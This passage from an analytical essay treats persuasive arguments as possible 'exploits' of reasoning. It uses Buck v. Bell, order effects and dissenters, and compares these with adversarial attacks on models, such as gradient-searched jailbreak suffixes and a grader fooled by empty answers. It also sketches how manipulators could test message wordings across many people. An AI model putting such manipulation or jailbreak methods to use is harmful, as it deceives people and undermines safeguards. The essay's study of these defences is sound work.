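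Nguyen describes how a manipulator might do this. Understanding lets people connect facts, sort new cases and explain them to others, so the manipulator offers a system of thought that makes all of this feel easy. The system is easier to design because it doesn't have to be accurate, and it doesn't have to withstand close study as long as people lose interest in studying it. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and institutions' use of simple numbers, such as a student's average grade. Institutions often have good administrative reasons for using these numbers, and a student can start treating the average as the measure of an education without anyone intending harm.

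In the calculation above, the reasoner chooses how many times to examine an argument. An argument that creates a false sense of clarity may keep the reasoner from examining it again, so it can succeed without being one of the few that would survive ten examinations.

Clarity resembles the fragile patterns that image classifiers rely on, because it predicts the truth only while nobody is manipulating it. Suppose 60% of the claims a person meets are true, and that true claims feel clear 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. A claim that feels clear is then true with probability

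$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = 75\%.$$

If manipulators also make false claims feel clear 80% of the time, the probability falls back to 60%, and the feeling is no evidence either way. If false claims feel clear more often than that, a strong sense of clarity becomes a reason for suspicion. Nguyen recommends learning this suspicion, and compares it to many people's learned distrust of snacks that taste a little too good.

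People can learn when to distrust a feeling of clarity only if they find out when it has misled them. Engineers can tell that a theory of bridge-building is false when bridges fall down, but Nguyen points out that morality has no such obvious test. So values are a particularly good target for manipulation that exploits this feeling, and mistakes about them are particularly hard to learn from.

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, which supports a simple form of the idea. Nguyen presents the rest as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence.

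### An argument that convinced eight judges out of nine

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilize people it considered "feeble-minded". The argument was essentially that the state may impose a medical procedure to protect the public, as it does with compulsory vaccination, and that sterilization would protect the public from inherited disability. In a comment on Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), a law student who had researched the history reports that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments.

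Most people now think the justices were wrong, but that doesn't make the argument an exploit, because judges can reason well from a false record and still reach a terrible decision. Bad evidence was partly to blame here. Historians have since concluded that Carrie Buck, the woman the state wanted to sterilize, had no intellectual disability, and her own lawyer called no witnesses.

An argument is an exploit if it would have persuaded people equally well had its conclusion been wrong. When the conclusion is partly about values, nobody can check this directly, so we need indirect tests.

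Two people who start with the same views and read the same arguments should reach the same conclusion, whichever argument they read first. To test whether they do, researchers could randomly give half of a group the case for sterilization first and the other half the case against it, then have each half read the other case. If 70% of one half and 40% of the other ended up in favour, the order would have decided the answer for at least about 30% of people.

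Alexander describes an order effect of this kind from his own reading. A book of false ancient history by Immanuel Velikovsky convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested order more systematically. The order in which professional philosophers read versions of a moral dilemma affected their judgements about as much as it affected those of other academics. Giving them time and encouraging them to consider the case in other ways didn't reduce the effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that reflection can leave a shared weakness in place, although a few minutes' thought about an invented case is a weak form of reflection.

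Researchers could restate an argument to test whether its wording or its reasons persuade people. The comparison between sterilization and vaccination sounds reasonable in one sentence, but a longer version would have to mention that vaccination leaves people able to have children and sterilization doesn't. If people accept the short version and reject the long one, the wording probably persuaded them more than the reasons did. Researchers could also keep the reasoning and change who it applies to, for instance by asking whether the state may sterilize judges with a family history of heart disease. A clumsy restatement can spoil a good argument, so researchers would need several to show much.

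One test is to see whether the same speaker or technique can also persuade similar people of the opposite conclusion. If so, that success is little evidence of which conclusion is right. Alexander finally distrusted his own judgement because several other writers on ancient history seemed just as convincing, though their theories couldn't all be true. The experiment in which an AI moved people both towards and away from conspiracy theories applied this test to factual beliefs.

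The test works less well for values. People love the town they grew up in, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. That love fails the test, but few would call it the result of manipulation. Conversely, the effect of the novel that creates egoists might depend on its exact content, so that nobody could write an equally effective novel for altruism. The novel would then pass the test even if it was an exploit.

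Another approach is to show people how the argument persuaded them. If they think it shouldn't have persuaded them that way, they have found a fault by their own standards. In principle, an attacker could design an argument that still seemed convincing after this examination, after an examination of the examination, and so on indefinitely. The researchers who raised this possibility struggled to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and weren't sure that such an argument would count as unreasonable. I think they are right to be unsure, because any grounds for calling it an exploit would have to come from outside the minds it had persuaded.

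### Dissent from minds that formed differently

Pierce Butler was the only justice who dissented in *Buck v. Bell*. He was Catholic, and his church opposed sterilization. He gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he saw a flaw in the argument or followed his religion. Either way, his upbringing may have protected him from an argument that worked on the others.

A dissenter is most informative when they formed differently enough to lack the group's weakness but can still recognize a good argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an argument which has convinced a whole group is bad. An outsider rejects 70% of the bad arguments that convince the group, and 10% of the good ones. If the outsider rejects this argument, the chance that it is bad rises to

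$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 64\%.$$

If the outsider shares the group's weakness and also rejects only 10% of the bad arguments, the chance stays at 20%. This is the same problem as counting ten related models as ten independent tests.

Someone could patch a mind against any one exploit. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any given argument, someone could in principle build a mind that rejects it. He adds that even persuading every person with an intact brain would be very different from persuading every possible mind. If a mind was built to reject an argument, its disagreement is no evidence of whether the argument is good.

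Researchers could choose outsiders by testing them on questions with known answers and keeping those who are usually right when they disagree with the group. The results might not carry over to values, since an outsider may reject a moral argument just because they want different things. Asking which step they reject would help, because an objection that the conclusion doesn't follow is easier to assess than a different preference about the conclusion.

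Good outsiders may also be hard to find. People from different traditions still have similar brains. Language models run on very different hardware, but they learned from human writing, and human persuasion techniques work on them. An attacker can discredit outsiders in advance. Nguyen describes belief systems that attribute all disagreement to a hostile conspiracy, so that dissent seems to confirm the belief.

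### What attackers can't easily do to people

Researchers attacking models had advantages that people trying to manipulate other people usually lack. They could often compute a gradient and try thousands of versions of an attack on a frozen model that kept no memory of failed attempts. A person who sees through one attempt will be more careful about the next and may warn others.

Attackers have two ways to get around this, and both depend on people sharing weaknesses. One is to spread their attempts over many people. If people are similar enough, testing a new person is almost as good as testing the same person with their memory erased. To compare 1,000 wordings of a message, attackers could show each one to a different group of 100 people, which would usually measure its success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Nobody would see more than one wording, so nobody could learn from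 the failures.

Attackers can also practise on a model of people, which gives them gradients and unlimited attempts. Researchers did this with networks that learned to predict human choices in simple games. But if the model is only roughly right, a long search will start to exploit its peculiarities instead of people's, as happened when further optimisation made jailbreak suffixes work better on their source models but worse on commercial ones. It is much easier to learn what people will click on or agree with today than what they will still endorse after years of thought, because each example of a lasting judgement takes years to collect. There is therefore much stronger reason to expect effective attacks on quick judgements than on reflection.

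An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now holds the intended view, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and both can change a person's mind. Cutting off all outside influence would stop the manipulation but also block the useful information.

One proposed defence divides an argument among many reasoners, so that each judges only a small piece. A phrase or story that overwhelms a single reader might have no effect on the group. But the system still has to combine their judgments into a verdict, and critics object that it could be exploitable even if each reasoner was safe. The researcher who proposed the method later concluded that it couldn't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

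A reflective reasoner could also collect examples of its own failures and train on them, as researchers did for the grader that accepted empty answers. That was enough for the grader but not for the Go programs, so success would depend on whether the reasoner found the general fault. Self-repair could also make the reasoner worse, which losing a game doesn't do to a frozen Go program. If the reasoner adopts a bad standard of evidence, it may use that standard to judge every later correction.

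### Refusing arguments one cannot refute

People have a simpler defence than any of these, which is to ignore an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it. Alexander calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and defends it. After his experience with Velikovsky, he decided to accept what professional archaeologists say about ancient history, however good the arguments against them sound. If false arguments in some field are as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and he should keep the view he started with.

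A person can say that an argument seems sound and still decline to act on it. Image classifiers can't hold back like this in the ordinary setup, because they have to choose a label. Alexander notes that even the cleverest people he knows don't live by some famous philosophical arguments that they can't refute. He describes similar caution across the medical profession. Many medical studies turn out to be wrong, so responsible doctors wait for repeated studies and reviews before they change their practice.

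Alexander acknowledges that refusal has drawbacks. People who never accept a surprising argument can't discover that a basic belief of their society is false, and everyone else depends on the few who make such discoveries. The policy also protects whatever a person believed first. Someone who grew up with a cruel custom could use the policy to ignore every argument for reform, and if the custom had spread through an exploit, refusal would keep the exploit in place.

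A reasoner can reduce these drawbacks by continuing to think about an argument while putting off any action it couldn't undo. It could take the argument seriously, look for people who reject it, and come back to it later. Under such a rule, the Virginia authorities could have gone on believing in eugenics for years without sterilizing anyone. Delay has a downside when the argument is right, and it may be all an attacker wants. But it allows time to discover a shared mistake before the harm is permanent.
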